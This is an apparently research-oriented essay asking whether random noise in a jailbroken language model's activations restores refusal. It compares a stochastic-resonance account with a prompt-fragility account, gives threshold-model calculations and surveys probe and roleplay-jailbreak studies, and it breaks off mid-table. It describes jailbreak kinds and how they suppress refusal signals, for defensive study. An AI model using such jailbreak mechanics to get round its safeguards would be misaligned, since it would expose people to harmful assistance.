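# Can added noise restore a jailbroken language model's refusal?

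## The question and the background it needs

A jailbreak is a prompt or context that gets a language model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks stop working when a small part of the prompt changes. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe this effect in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*. An attacker starts with a plainly harmful request, which the model refuses, and rewrites it repeatedly until the model complies. The researchers found that disturbing the numbers that represent the jailbreak's last word inside the model, sometimes only one number out of thousands, can make the model refuse again. Weak disturbances often change nothing and strong ones tend to produce gibberish, so the researchers had to search for those that worked.

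There are two possible explanations for how the random disturbance restored the refusal. The model may have carried a signal all along that the request was harmful, but one too weak to trigger a refusal, and the disturbance may have pushed that signal over the threshold. Physicists call this kind of effect stochastic resonance. The more mundane explanation is that the disturbance spoiled the jailbreak, which is a finely tuned piece of text.

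Which of these answers is right affects how a defender should use noise. If noise works by lifting a weak signal, the defender should look for the noise level that suits the signal and expect little help against jailbreaks that remove the signal. If noise works by corrupting the text, the defender should add noise to the words that cause the jailbreak.

### Tokens, activations and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. As *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) explains, the model takes a sequence of tokens and produces a probability for every possible next token. The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. This process produces every reply, including a refusal, one token at a time.

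The model first looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers). The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer updates every token's vector and mixes in information from the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation, also commonly called a hidden state. By the later layers, the activation at the last token of a prompt can reflect the whole prompt, so researchers often measure activations there.

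An activation with several thousand numbers is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and some directions in that space have a meaning that researchers can test. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), find a direction for harmfulness by averaging the activations for harmful instructions and subtracting the average for harmless ones. If *a* is an activation and *d* is such a direction, scaled to length one, the dot product *a · d* measures how far *a* lies along *d*.

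Researchers can also change activations directly. Steering replaces *a* with *a + αd*, where *d* is a fixed direction chosen by the researcher and the number α sets the strength of the change. Adding noise replaces *a* with *a + ε*, where each number in ε is drawn at random with standard deviation σ, the noise level. The noise is spread across all directions, so only a small part of it falls along any one of them.

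Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that one direction largely governs refusal. Pushing the model's activations along this direction makes refusal more likely, and removing it from them makes refusal less likely. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness along a separate direction. They took harmless instructions and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". The answer generally stayed "No" when they steered along the refusal direction, even though the same steering makes models refuse harmless instructions.

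Researchers test whether an activation carries a piece of information by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, trained a probe to separate harmful prompts from benign ones using the activation at the prompt's last token. On the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe reached an AUC of 0.996, which means it scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen benign one 99.6% of the time.

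A probe could score that well by detecting violent vocabulary, so Kwon tested it on prompts that sound dangerous but are not, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). On a scale from 0 to 1, these scored 0.21 on average, compared with 0.49 for unsafe prompts from the same collection, so the probe does respond to more than alarming words. But harmful prompts phrased like its training data scored 0.97, which means it is much less sensitive to harm in unfamiliar wording. A low score from such a probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has failed to detect the harm.

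"Harm recognition" here means an internal state that distinguishes a harmful request from a matched benign one, whether or not the model refuses. Matching the requests guards against the vocabulary problem. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) uses the pair "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?", which have the same grammar but ask for different things.

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. The researchers in that study therefore also patched activations, copying them from one run of the model into another, three layers at a time. Some patches triggered a full refusal. Others only made the reply begin with "I'm", the start of a typical "I'm sorry", and the model then continued with something like "I'm happy".

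All of these methods require access to a model's internal numbers, so most of the evidence comes from open models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. These models are far smaller and weaker than the leading commercial systems of late 2026.

### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A model that has only learned to predict text has no particular tendency to decline a dangerous request. Developers add that tendency afterwards, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's replies and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This usually works for plainly worded requests. Of the four small models in Kwon's main experiments, three refused nearly every plain harmful prompt, while the fourth, SmolLM2-1.7B, refused 63%.

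The training is less dependable when the wording changes. NC State, the university in North Carolina, gives an example in an article about its researchers' work on safety training: a model becomes more likely to explain how to steal money if the user says the money will help people. Jailbreaks exploit this gap systematically, and they come in several broad kinds:

- Some attach a string of apparent nonsense to the request, which a search program has optimised to produce compliance.
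- Some rewrite the request in fluent language, often with a second language model proposing the revisions.
- Some place it inside a story or a roleplay.
- Some leave the prompt alone and force the model's reply to begin with words of agreement.

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield harmful compliance. Xu, in a thesis at Dartmouth College, sorts replies to harmful requests into refusals and harmful compliance, in which the model gives unsafe assistance. Disturbing the prompt or the activations makes a third outcome, gibberish, common. The attack success rate can therefore mislead readers about whether noise restores refusal, because it would fall to zero if every reply became gibberish, even though the model refused no more often.

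### Stochastic resonance

For example, suppose a listener hears a sound only when it reaches a level of 10, in arbitrary units, and a faint tone peaks at 8. In silence, the listener hears nothing. If a soft random hiss occasionally adds 2 or more, the sum of tone and hiss sometimes reaches 10. This happens mostly at the tone's peaks, where the gap is smallest, so the moments of hearing follow the tone's rhythm. If the hiss grows much louder, the sum reaches 10 at any moment and the rhythm disappears. *The effects of background white noise on memory performance* uses the same illustration, and experiments have found benefits of this kind in human hearing, touch and vision.

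The tone in this example is a subthreshold signal, meaning one too weak to trigger the response by itself. Stochastic resonance occurs when some nonzero level of noise improves how well a nonlinear system detects or transmits a signal. A system is nonlinear if its output does not scale in proportion to its input, and a system with a threshold is the simplest example. *What Is Stochastic Resonance?* (McDonnell and Abbott, 2009) describes the signature of the effect as a curve of performance against noise that rises to a single peak and then falls. *Behavioural stochastic resonance across the lifespan* (Di Ponzio, Battaglini and colleagues, 2024) describes the same inverted U in studies of human perception. The physicist Roberto Benzi introduced the term in 1980 for a proposed explanation of the rhythm of the ice ages, and scientists still debate that application.

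A peak in performance at a nonzero noise level is not enough to show stochastic resonance. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) describes networks that also perform best with some noise, but it distinguishes this effect from stochastic resonance. Anyone who claims stochastic resonance has to identify the signal, the threshold and the improvement.

### Two accounts of why refusal returns

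Applied to jailbreaks, the idea is that harm recognition plays the part of the faint tone and refusal the part of hearing it. This is the resonance account, on which noise restores refusal by lifting surviving harm recognition over the refusal threshold. It rests on five premises:

1. The jailbroken model still represents the request as harmful.
2. Refusal occurs when a signal derived from that representation passes a threshold.
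3. The jailbreak leaves the signal below the threshold but within reach.
4. Noise reaches the signal before the threshold without wrecking the rest of the computation.
5. Noise raises refusal of harmful requests more than refusal of benign ones.

Premise 1 may well be true of some jailbreaks and false of others. *HARC* (2026) compares three attacks while the model is still processing the prompt. A roleplay prompt called DAN suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, whereas CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, suppressed both. If that is right, the resonance account could at best explain what noise does to jailbreaks like DAN, because CodeAttack would leave little signal for noise to lift, at least at that stage.

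Premise 2 claims that the signal must cross a threshold to trigger refusal. The chance of refusal might instead rise gradually with the signal, in which case noise would help much less. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) describe something close to a threshold. They analysed seven jailbreak methods and concluded that these move activations beyond a "safety boundary". But they also report that models become less sensitive to harm beyond that boundary. This fits poorly with premise 3, which requires a signal that is still informative and only slightly too weak. If the signal is *s* and the threshold is *θ*, the gap *θ − s* must be small enough for noise to bridge fairly often at a level the model can tolerate.

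Premise 4 could fail in two ways. Random noise spreads over thousands of dimensions, so enough noise to shift the refusal signal may damage everything else first and leave gibberish. Noise may also arrive too late. In the DAN attack, *HARC* finds that the harmfulness and refusal signals recover strongly while the model is writing its reply, by which time the reply is already heading toward compliance. Because the signals are already strong at that point, they don't need amplifying, and adding noise then would not fit the resonance account even if it helped.

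Premise 5 distinguishes better detection of harmful requests from a general increase in refusals. The hit rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign requests that it refuses. Suppose noise raises the hit rate on jailbroken requests from 5% to 45%. If the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 3%, the model has become better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. If it rises from 1% to 41%, the noise has mostly made the model refuse more requests of both kinds, which is not evidence of resonance.

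On the fragility account, noise restores refusal by damaging the part of the prompt that makes the jailbreak work. The remaining prompt is close to the plain harmful request, so the model refuses it as it would have without the jailbreak.

Lin and colleagues favour this second explanation. They call successful jailbreak prompts "inherently fragile" because attackers need many rounds of refinement to find one and most similar prompts fail. Their argument is plausible for optimised suffixes and repeatedly rewritten requests, but less obviously so for a stock roleplay prompt that people reuse with many different requests.

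Evidence about where the noise has to be added, and whether its effect depends on how much of the model's ability to recognize harm has survived, is more useful for deciding between the two accounts than the return of refusal or a low false-alarm rate. We would expect refusal to return under either account. A low false-alarm rate doesn't distinguish them either, because a benign prompt contains no jailbreak to disrupt and no harmful request to refuse.

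As of early December 2026, no published study appears to test directly for stochastic resonance in refusal, but two cover parts of the question. Ludwig (2025), in *Stochastic Resonance Improves the Detection of Low Contrast Images*, trained a small network to recognise digits, lowered the contrast until the network no longer detected them, and recovered some of its performance by adding noise. This shows noise helping an artificial network detect a subthreshold signal, though the network is far simpler than a language model. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports that noise can create or remove a refusal in Huginn-3.5B, a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. In one example, the model without added noise answered a harmful request with what looked like a copied Reddit moderation notice, while some of the noisy runs produced a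 proper refusal. That request did not use a jailbreak, however. A direct test would give a model jailbroken requests and matched benign ones, increase the random noise in steps, and record the hit rate and false-alarm rate at each step, along with the strength of the harm signal before noise was added.

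## When noise helps a threshold detector

A short calculation of how noise affects the simplest detector, which has one signal and one threshold, can help predict what a direct test for resonance in refusal should find. It replaces a loose analogy with numbers that an experiment could contradict.

### The narrow and the broad definition

Physicists first used the term "stochastic resonance" for systems like the one described in Gammaitoni, Hänggi and colleagues' 1998 review, *Stochastic resonance*, where a particle sits in one of two wells separated by a barrier. A weak force pushes the particle back and forth at regular intervals, but never hard enough to get it over the barrier by itself. Random jolts occasionally carry it across. The particle crosses more easily when the force is pushing it the right way, so the crossings tend to synchronize with the force.

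The particle responds most strongly to the force when the average wait between crossings is about half the force's period. Stronger noise shortens this wait. In the review's standard version, where the barrier has a height of 1/4, noise of strength 0.1 gives an average wait of about 54 time units, so it is best for a force with a period of about 108. Halving the noise makes the wait about twelve times longer, so the particle misses most cycles. With much stronger noise, it crosses many times in each cycle, and the crossings no longer follow the force. In Benzi's theory of the ice ages, the two wells represent a cold and a warm climate, and the weak force is a variation of about 0.1% in the sunlight reaching the Earth.

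Researchers later applied the term "stochastic resonance" to systems with no wells and no regular rhythm, including simple threshold detectors. McDonnell and Abbott argue for the broadest use, which covers any benefit that noise brings to signal processing in a nonlinear system. They still require an identifiable input and output, which rules out cases where noise makes a system oscillate more regularly without an input signal.

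Only the broad definition could apply to a single prompt, because a request for bomb-making instructions has no period for the model's behaviour to synchronise with. At most, the model might have what physicists call a static threshold, where the output depends on the signal's present value and not on the system's earlier motion.

Even under the broad definition, stochastic resonance requires noise to improve results across a set of harmful and benign requests. One noisy run that refuses one jailbroken prompt does not meet that requirement, although the refusal may be welcome.

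### How this differs from dithering

Engineers have long used a related technique called dithering. Digital equipment rounds each measurement to the nearest available level, so if the levels are 0 and 1, a value of 0.3 always becomes 0. If an engineer adds a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 before rounding, the result is 1 on 30% of attempts and 0 on the rest. A single reading can then be further from the true value than before, but the average over many attempts is 0.3. *Harnessing the Power of Noise* (Abdolazimi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) traces the use of this technique on images back to 1962.

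Refusal resembles rounding to one of two levels, so it is natural to compare it with dithering, which means adding noise before rounding. Wannamaker, Lipshitz and Vanderkooy (2000) argue in *Stochastic resonance as dithering* that many static systems that show stochastic resonance are dithered quantizers, devices that round a signal after noise has been added. On their view, averaging the device's output over the noise is enough to predict whether the effect will occur. McDonnell and Abbott accept the overlap under the broad definition of stochastic resonance, and say that dithering exploits it. Under the narrow definition, the two are quite different.

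For refusal, the more useful distinction is that dithering is a deliberate technique, while stochastic resonance is an effect that can occur whether or not anyone intends it. Engineers use dithering to make rounding errors random, often with signals that are already strong enough to register. Dithering also relies on averaging. A sound recording already has thousands of samples per second to average, but a chatbot user normally gets one reply, so a defender who wants the benefit of averaging has to run the same prompt several times.

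### The threshold model

Let *s* be the strength of the signal, *θ* the threshold and *n* a random number. The detector fires when *s + n* is greater than *θ*. If *n* follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then

P(fire) = Q((θ − s)/σ)

where Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Q(0) is one half, Q(1) is about 16% and Q(2) is about 2%. The chance of firing therefore depends only on the distance to the threshold, measured in units of the noise level.

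Suppose that the refusal threshold is 1, that a jailbroken harmful request has a signal of 0.6 and that a benign request has a signal of 0. These values are purely illustrative. Without noise the detector refuses neither request. With noise, the formula gives these refusal rates:

| Noise level σ | Hit rate (jailbroken request) | False-alarm rate (benign request) | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
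| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.3% | below 0.1% | 2.3 |
| 0.4 | 15.9% | 0.6% | 15.2 |
| 0.68 | 27.7% | 7.0% | 20.7 |
| 1 | 34.5% | 15.9% | 18.6 |
| 2 | 42.1% | 30.9% | 11.2 |
| 5 | 46.8% | 42.1% | 4.7 |

The hit rate keeps rising towards one half as the noise grows, because very strong noise overwhelms the signal and makes each decision a coin toss. The false-alarm rate also approaches one half. Only the difference between the two rates follows the inverted U characteristic of stochastic resonance, so an experimenter who measured only how often noise restores refusal would miss the peak.

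The peak's location follows from a little calculus. Write *a* for the harmful request's distance to the threshold (0.4) and *b* for the benign request's (1). The gap is Q(a/σ) − Q(b/σ). It stops growing when a small increase in noise adds as many false alarms as hits, which happens when

a · exp(−a²/2σ²) = b · exp(−b²/2σ²)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

σ² = (b² − a²) / (2 ln(b/a))

With these distances, σ² is 0.84/1.83, or about 0.46, so the best σ is about 0.68. *Error-probability noise benefits in threshold neural signal detection* (Patel and Kosko, 2009) derives a more general formula that accounts for how common each kind of signal is.

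That refinement matters because most requests to a chatbot are benign. If harmful and benign requests are equally common, the detector without noise misclassifies half of them, and the best noise level cuts this to about 40%. If 90% are benign, Patel and Kosko's formula gives a best σ of only 0.37. The hit rate is then about 14% and the false-alarm rate about 0.3%, and the share of wrong decisions falls from 10% to 8.9%. This small benefit shrinks further as harmful requests become rarer.

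The benefit also depends heavily on how far the jailbreak has lowered the signal. If the jailbroken request has a signal of 0.9, the best noise level gives a 41% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate. At 0.2, the best noise level gives a 19% hit rate and a 13% false-alarm rate. At 0, jailbroken and harmless requests have the same signal, so the detector refuses both equally often at any noise level.

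The formula limits how often noise can restore refusal. If the signal *s* is below the threshold and the noise is as likely to push down as up, a model with one chance to refuse per run will do so at most half the time. If noise restores refusal in 80% of runs, there must be another explanation. The noise may have raised *s* itself by disrupting the jailbreak, which is how the fragility account would appear in the formula. Or, because a language model writes its reply token by token, fresh noise may have given it several separate chances to start refusing.

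The example also assumes that the threshold is perfectly sharp. Language models already have some randomness, because the software picks each token according to its probability. A detector with built-in noise behaves like one whose chance of refusing rises gradually with the signal. If the built-in noise in the example had a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap would already be 18.9 points without added noise, and the best extra noise would raise it only to 20.7. If the built-in noise were 0.68 or more, extra noise could only shrink the gap. Resonance can therefore explain less when the refusal response is more gradual.

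The threshold model also helps quantify the concern that noise wrecks the rest of the computation. Adding independent noise of standard deviation σ to every number in an activation moves it along any one direction by a random amount with that same standard deviation. If the activation has 4,096 numbers, the total disturbance has a length of about 64σ. To get typical movements of 0.68 along the refusal direction, a defender would therefore have to add a disturbance about 43 units long, whereas a push aimed along that direction would need to be only slightly longer than 0.4. Whether a language model can absorb the rest of the disturbance depends on how sensitive it is to movement in the other directions, which the threshold model does not describe.

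### Voting over noisy copies

A hit rate of 28% would make a poor safeguard. One noisy yes-or-no answer in the example carries only about 0.06 bits of information about whether the request is harmful, out of a possible 1. Repeating the process helps a great deal. Suppose the defender runs the same request 20 times with independent noise and blocks it if at least four runs end in refusal. Under the binomial distribution, a jailbroken request, with a 27.7% chance of refusal per run, is blocked about 85% of the time, while a benign request, with a 7.0% chance per run, is blocked about 5% of the time.

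The result depends heavily on how many of the 20 runs must refuse before the defender blocks a request. If one refusal is enough, the defender catches more than 99% of the jailbroken requests but also blocks 76% of the benign ones. A majority vote catches only about 1% of the jailbroken requests, which is worse than a single run, because each run refuses them less than half the time. Researchers who took majority votes over noisy copies could therefore conclude that noise does nothing, even in a system where the resonance account is exactly right.

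Voting also changes which noise level is best. A single run at σ = 0.4 has a smaller gap than one at 0.68, but its false alarms are very rare. With 20 runs and a rule of at least two refusals, the defender still catches about 85% of jailbroken requests and now blocks only 0.7% of benign ones. The best noise level depends on the decision rule as well as the language model, so two experiments on the same model could find peaks at different noise levels without contradicting each other.

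Voting works so well for the same reason dithering does. A single run gives only a yes or a no, but the share of runs that end in refusal shows roughly how strong the signal is. With enough runs, the defender could recover *s* almost exactly. But voting cannot make the model's harm signal better at identifying harm. If a benign question about drug overdoses produces the same signal of 0.6 as the jailbroken request, the defender will block it 85% of the time too.

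Patel and Kosko show that groups of detectors can benefit from noise even when a single detector does not. In one simulation, each of 36 groups received its own sample of the signal and passed it to one or more threshold units, each with independent noise. Noise helped only when groups had more than one unit, and the benefit grew with the number of units. Without noise, identical units in a group all produce the same output, so sixteen of them are no more informative than one. Noise makes their outputs differ, and the number that fire then carries information about the signal's strength.

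Added noise can improve a vote among several detectors even when the signal crosses the threshold on its own, an effect called suprathreshold stochastic resonance. It is the main subject of the book *Stochastic Resonance*, by McDonnell, Stocks and colleagues. So if voting helps a defender, that alone doesn't show that the jailbreak had left the signal just below the threshold.

### Signals that are already above the threshold

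A plain harmful request, which the model refuses without added noise, corresponds to a signal above the threshold, say 1.5. The detector always fires on this signal when there is no noise, but with noise it fails whenever the random number is below −0.5. The refusal rate falls to 89% at σ = 0.4, to 77% at σ = 0.68 and to 60% at σ = 2. Noise therefore moves refusal rates towards one half, raising them for weak signals and lowering them for strong ones.

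A certain amount of noise can also help people detect a weak touch. In *A model for stochastic resonance-type behavior in sensory perception*, Gong, Matthews and Qian (2002) use standard signal detection theory to try to explain this effect. Their model reproduces both improvements and losses in sensation from added noise.

If a defender adds noise to every prompt at σ = 0.68, the refusal rate in a single run rises by about 28 percentage points on jailbroken requests and falls by 23 on plain harmful ones. The overall hit rate therefore rises only if more than about 45% of harmful requests are jailbroken. Voting removes most of this problem, because a plain harmful request that each run refuses 77% of the time will almost certainly get at least four refusals in 20 runs. Another solution would be to run the model once without noise as well, and block the request if either that run or the vote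 produced a refusal.

The opposite effects are a more distinctive sign of a threshold than a peak is, but they should be compared at noise levels low enough that the model's replies still make sense. Stronger noise will probably reduce refusals of plain harmful requests even without a threshold, because some of the replies will be gibberish. There is also no reason to expect a real model's refusal rate to settle at one half under very strong noise, since the detector in this example can only fire or stay silent, while a language model can respond in many other ways.

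### When noise cannot help

Noise does not help a linear system. *Robustness against additional noise in cellular information transmission* (Tottori, Fujii and Kuroda, 2019) compares the linear case with the threshold case. In its linear model, the output is the input plus noise, so more noise always reduces the information the output carries about the input. If the input has a variance of 1, the output carries 1.16 bits when the noise variance is 1/4, 0.5 bits when it is 1, and 0.16 bits when it is 4.

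A threshold alone does not make noise helpful. When Tottori and colleagues set the threshold at the input's average, information still fell steadily as noise increased. Information peaked at a moderate noise level only when the threshold was much higher, roughly two standard deviations above the average. They measured information about the input's exact value, not about whether it was harmful or benign, so the two-standard-deviation figure does not carry over directly to refusal. But in both cases, noise helps when the threshold is so high that the signals of interest rarely reach it, and mostly hurts when many of them already do.

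Noise also cannot improve a detector that already makes the best possible use of its input. *Interplay between Detection Strategies and Stochastic Resonance Properties* (Addesso, Pierro and Filatrella, 2015) gives the example of a regular wave hidden in random noise. The best strategy is to compare the whole recording with the expected wave, and added noise makes that comparison worse. Stochastic resonance can help detectors that discard some of their input or whose threshold is in the wrong place.

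McDonnell and Abbott argue that the effect is more than a curiosity, because a badly set detector may not be fixable if the ideal one is too complicated to build. Addesso and colleagues add that the full signal sometimes can't be observed. In some superconducting devices, for example, physicists can observe when the system crosses a barrier but not how it moves before then.

How useful noise is to a defender also depends on access. Someone who can only send prompts to a closed model and read its replies can see whether it refuses but can't measure the signal behind the refusal. For that person, noise might be one of the few tools available. A developer can train a probe on the activations, as Kwon did, and read a graded harm signal without going through the refusal threshold. If such a probe works on jailbroken prompts, adding noise has little further benefit.

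Even when a threshold detector's signals are weak, the forbidden-interval theorem says that noise helps only if its average lies outside a certain interval. In *Stochastic resonance in noisy threshold neurons*, Kosko and Mitaim (2003) considered a detector that receives one of two signals, −A or A, both below the threshold θ. They proved that noise increases the information in the output if the average of the noise lies outside the interval from θ − A to θ + A. In *Quantum Forbidden-Interval Theorems for Stochastic Resonance*, Wilde and Kosko (2008) state the stronger form of the classical result, that noise helps if and only if the average is outside this interval.

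Without noise, neither signal reaches the threshold, so the output is always the same and carries no information. Adding some noise makes the output depend at least slightly on the signal, so the information must rise from zero at some point as the noise increases. This proof works for nearly every kind of noise, including noise with occasional very large spikes. But it guarantees only that some benefit exists, and Kosko and Mitaim warn that the benefit may not be significant.

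Patel and Kosko prove a similar result for the share of wrong decisions. In the example, the forbidden interval runs from 0.4 to 1, which are the two requests' distances to the threshold. Ordinary noise averages zero, which is outside this interval, so it can help. For a plain harmful request with a signal of 1.5, the interval runs from −0.5 to 1 and contains zero, so ordinary noise cannot help the detector tell that request from a benign one.

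To reduce wrong decisions, however, staying outside the interval is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose that 90% of requests are benign and that the noise follows a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values fairly often. Under Patel and Kosko's condition, no amount of this noise reduces the number of wrong decisions in the example, even though the noise is centred on zero, because its extreme values set off too many false alarms among the benign requests.

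### Why a constant push usually works better

Random variation doesn't help when the noise's average falls in the forbidden interval, because adding the average alone already separates the two requests. An average of 0.7, for example, raises the jailbroken request to 1.3 and the benign one to 0.7. Without random variation, the detector would refuse the first and accept the second every time, so variation around that average can only introduce mistakes.

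A defender could instead add 0.7 to every signal or lower the threshold from 1 to 0.3. Either change separates the two requests perfectly, whereas the best zero-average noise catches the harmful request 28% of the time and wrongly refuses the harmless one 7% of the time. In a language model, the equivalent of adding a constant is steering along the refusal direction.

Kay, Michels and colleagues (2006) proved in *Reducing probability of decision error using stochastic resonance* that, for any fixed detector that makes one of two decisions, the added random variable that minimises the chance of error is a constant. Adding noise amounts to choosing a constant at random each time, so the resulting error rate is an average of the error rates of those constants, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest value.

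The best noise is different if the defender wants to catch as many harmful requests as possible without exceeding a fixed false-alarm rate. Chen, Varshney and colleagues (2007) showed in *Theory of the Stochastic Resonance Effect in Signal Detection* that the defender then needs at most two fixed values, chosen at random in the right proportions, so the best noise is still nothing like a normal distribution. Suppose that adding one value gives a 40% hit rate with no false alarms, that adding a stronger one gives a 90% hit rate with a 10% false-alarm rate, and that the limit is 5%. Using each value half the time gives a 65% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. If no single value reaches 65% within the limit, the mixture is better than any constant.

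Chen and colleagues also calculated how much less ordinary noise helps. They studied a crude detector that checks only whether a measurement is positive or negative, with background noise that clusters around two values. Adding the best two-value mixture raised the detection rate by 18.1 percentage points without increasing false alarms. The best noise that was symmetric around zero raised it by 15.9 points, uniform noise by 9.0 and normally distributed noise by 6.9. When they spread the background noise out until its two clusters merged, the detector became optimal and no added noise could improve it.

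The shape of the noise matters in the worked example too. If the random number is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the detector refuses the jailbroken request 30% of the time and never refuses the benign one, because the noise cannot push a signal of 0 past the threshold. This result is better than any in the table above. A defender who adds uniform noise to thousands of separate numbers would probably not get this advantage, because the movement along the refusal direction is then a sum of many small independent contributions, and such sums tend to follow a normal distribution.

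If someone selects a noise draw because it works and then reuses it, it acts as a constant offset rather than noise, and its success provides little evidence about stochastic resonance. Lin and colleagues searched for disturbances that brought refusal back, so their success rate after the search is not comparable with the 28% in the example. The comparable figure would be the average success rate over all the random disturbances at a given strength, including those that failed.

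A rise in performance as noise increases can also mislead. Patel and Kosko distinguish "total" stochastic resonance, where performance improves as soon as the noise rises above zero, from "partial" stochastic resonance, where it improves only over some range of higher noise levels. In one of their examples, the threshold is already in the best place, so noise can never beat the noise-free result, yet performance still rises over part of the range. An experimenter who started at a moderate noise level would see an improvement and might credit the noise, when turning it off would have worked at least as well. Experiments therefore need a comparison with no noise.

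### What the resonance account predicts

The threshold model gives the resonance account five predictions. The best known is that there is an optimal noise level, but this is probably the weakest test because the fragility account also allows for a peak. Mild noise might leave a jailbreak intact, moderate noise might break it, and strong noise might turn the reply into gibberish. The predictions about the strength of the surviving signal are harder to explain by fragility, which should make the outcome depend mainly on how easily the jailbreak's wording breaks.

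| Prediction | In the worked example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| There is an optimal noise level | The gap between hits and false alarms peaks at σ ≈ 0.68 for a single run | The gap is never larger than it is without noise |
| The benefit depends on distance to the threshold | The best gap is about 40 points at *s* = 0.9, 21 at 0.6 and 5 at 0.2 | Refusal returns equally often whether the surviving harm signal is strong or weak |
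| The particular random draw does not matter once averaged | Any large set of fresh draws at σ = 0.68 gives a hit rate of about 28% | Draws that push equally far along the refusal direction have very different effects |
| Noise has opposite effects above and below the threshold | Refusal rises from 0% to 28% at *s* = 0.6 and falls from 100% to 77% at *s* = 1.5 | Noise restores refusal in well over half of single runs |
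| Noise fails where recognition is absent | At *s* = 0, the detector refuses harmful and benign requests equally often | Noise restores selective refusal although no harm signal has survived |

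## Whether a jailbroken model still recognises harmful intent

In the threshold model, noise cannot bring back selective refusal if a jailbreak has removed the harm signal entirely. The resonance account therefore depends on which jailbreaks leave a signal behind. Published measurements seem to disagree about this, partly because they bear on three different claims:

- Harm is decodable, which means that someone with access to the activations can tell a harmful request from a benign one.
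- The model uses this information, so changing it changes something the model does, such as how it answers a question about harm.
- The model refuses because of this information, so changing it changes whether the model refuses.

A probe can show that harm is decodable, which is all Premise 1 needs, but it can't show that the model uses this information to refuse. The model could use it only to answer questions about harm. Resonance lifts the harm signal, so noise can restore refusal this way only if that signal also contributes to refusal.

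### Where harmfulness and refusal appear in a prompt

Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to close it and open the model's turn. Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refuse harmful instructions much less often without these tokens, which suggests that the decision to refuse sometimes forms there. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

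To tell harmfulness from refusal, the researchers looked at plain harmful instructions that models had wrongly accepted and plain harmless ones they had wrongly refused. At both the last token of the instruction and the end of the prompt, they separately averaged the activations for correctly refused harmful instructions and correctly accepted harmless ones, then checked which average the mistakes were closer to. Wrongly accepted harmful instructions were closer to the harmful group at the last token of the instruction, but closer to the accepted group at the end of the prompt. Wrongly refused harmless instructions showed the reverse pattern. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens, but the last token of the instruction was the only one where both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model.

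These results show that harm can be decoded even when the model fails to refuse. They don't rule out that the model recognises the harm and then misjudges it a few tokens later, a possibility Zhao and colleagues raise themselves. Their main evidence against this is the steering test described earlier, in which steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about whether a request could cause harm, while steering along the refusal direction generally did not.

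That test is more convincing for harmfulness than for refusal. The prompt told the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. A model pushed towards refusing might say "No" because it is declining the request. When a reader asked what would happen without the prescribed answers, Zhao and colleagues replied that the outputs could be mixed, and that the model might ignore the question and decline. Declining would not explain a switch to "Certainly", so the test is good evidence that models use harm information. Steering along the harmfulness direction also makes models refuse harmless instructions, which suggests that this information can cause refusal, at least without a jailbreak.

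Zhao and colleagues then applied the same measurements to jailbreaks that used optimised suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. The jailbroken requests generally resembled requests the model would accept when measured at the end of the prompt, but some kinds still looked clearly harmful when measured at the end of the instruction. Persuasion is the best-documented case. On the model Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness reading caught 75% of persuasion prompts that had got past the model. Most of these prompts therefore weakened refusal without reversing the harmfulness judgement, but about a quarter no longer looked harmful by this measure.

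A model can also represent a prompt as harmful and still comply when an attacker forces its reply to begin with "Sure, here is". Kwon found that the harmful prompts models complied with under this attack had average harmfulness probe scores of 0.91 to 0.98, about as high as those of prompts the models refused without it. But the attack could not have changed these scores, because the probe uses the activation at the prompt's last token, which the model computes before it reaches the forced words. Separate evidence is therefore needed for jailbreaks that change the prompt itself.

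### What roleplay does to the harm signal

The most detailed evidence on a jailbreak of that kind comes from Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They wrote four roleplay prompts, which present a request as part of an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study. They paired each harmful request with a benign one that had the same topic, grammatical form and output format. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters refused 41% to 99% of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and request set. Inside the roleplays, average refusal rates fell to between 0% and 10%.

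The researchers measured how well the difference between harmful and benign requests survived the roleplay. Let *r* be the average activation for plain harmful requests minus the average for their benign partners, and let *δ* be the same difference when both requests are inside the roleplay. The score is

(δ · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means the original difference remains at full strength, and a score of 0 means none of it remains along its original direction. Both requests in a pair are inside the same roleplay text, so most of that text's effect on the activations cancels out.

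The researchers calculated this score over the request's own tokens and over the tokens that introduce the model's answer. They used only requests the model had refused without the roleplay, and separated those where the roleplay succeeded from those where the model still refused. The ranges below cover the final quarter of layers in the three models that had both outcomes. AdvBench and HarmBench are standard collections of harmful requests.

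| Collection and position | Roleplay removed the refusal | Model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, at the request | 0.75–0.80 | 0.74–0.83 |
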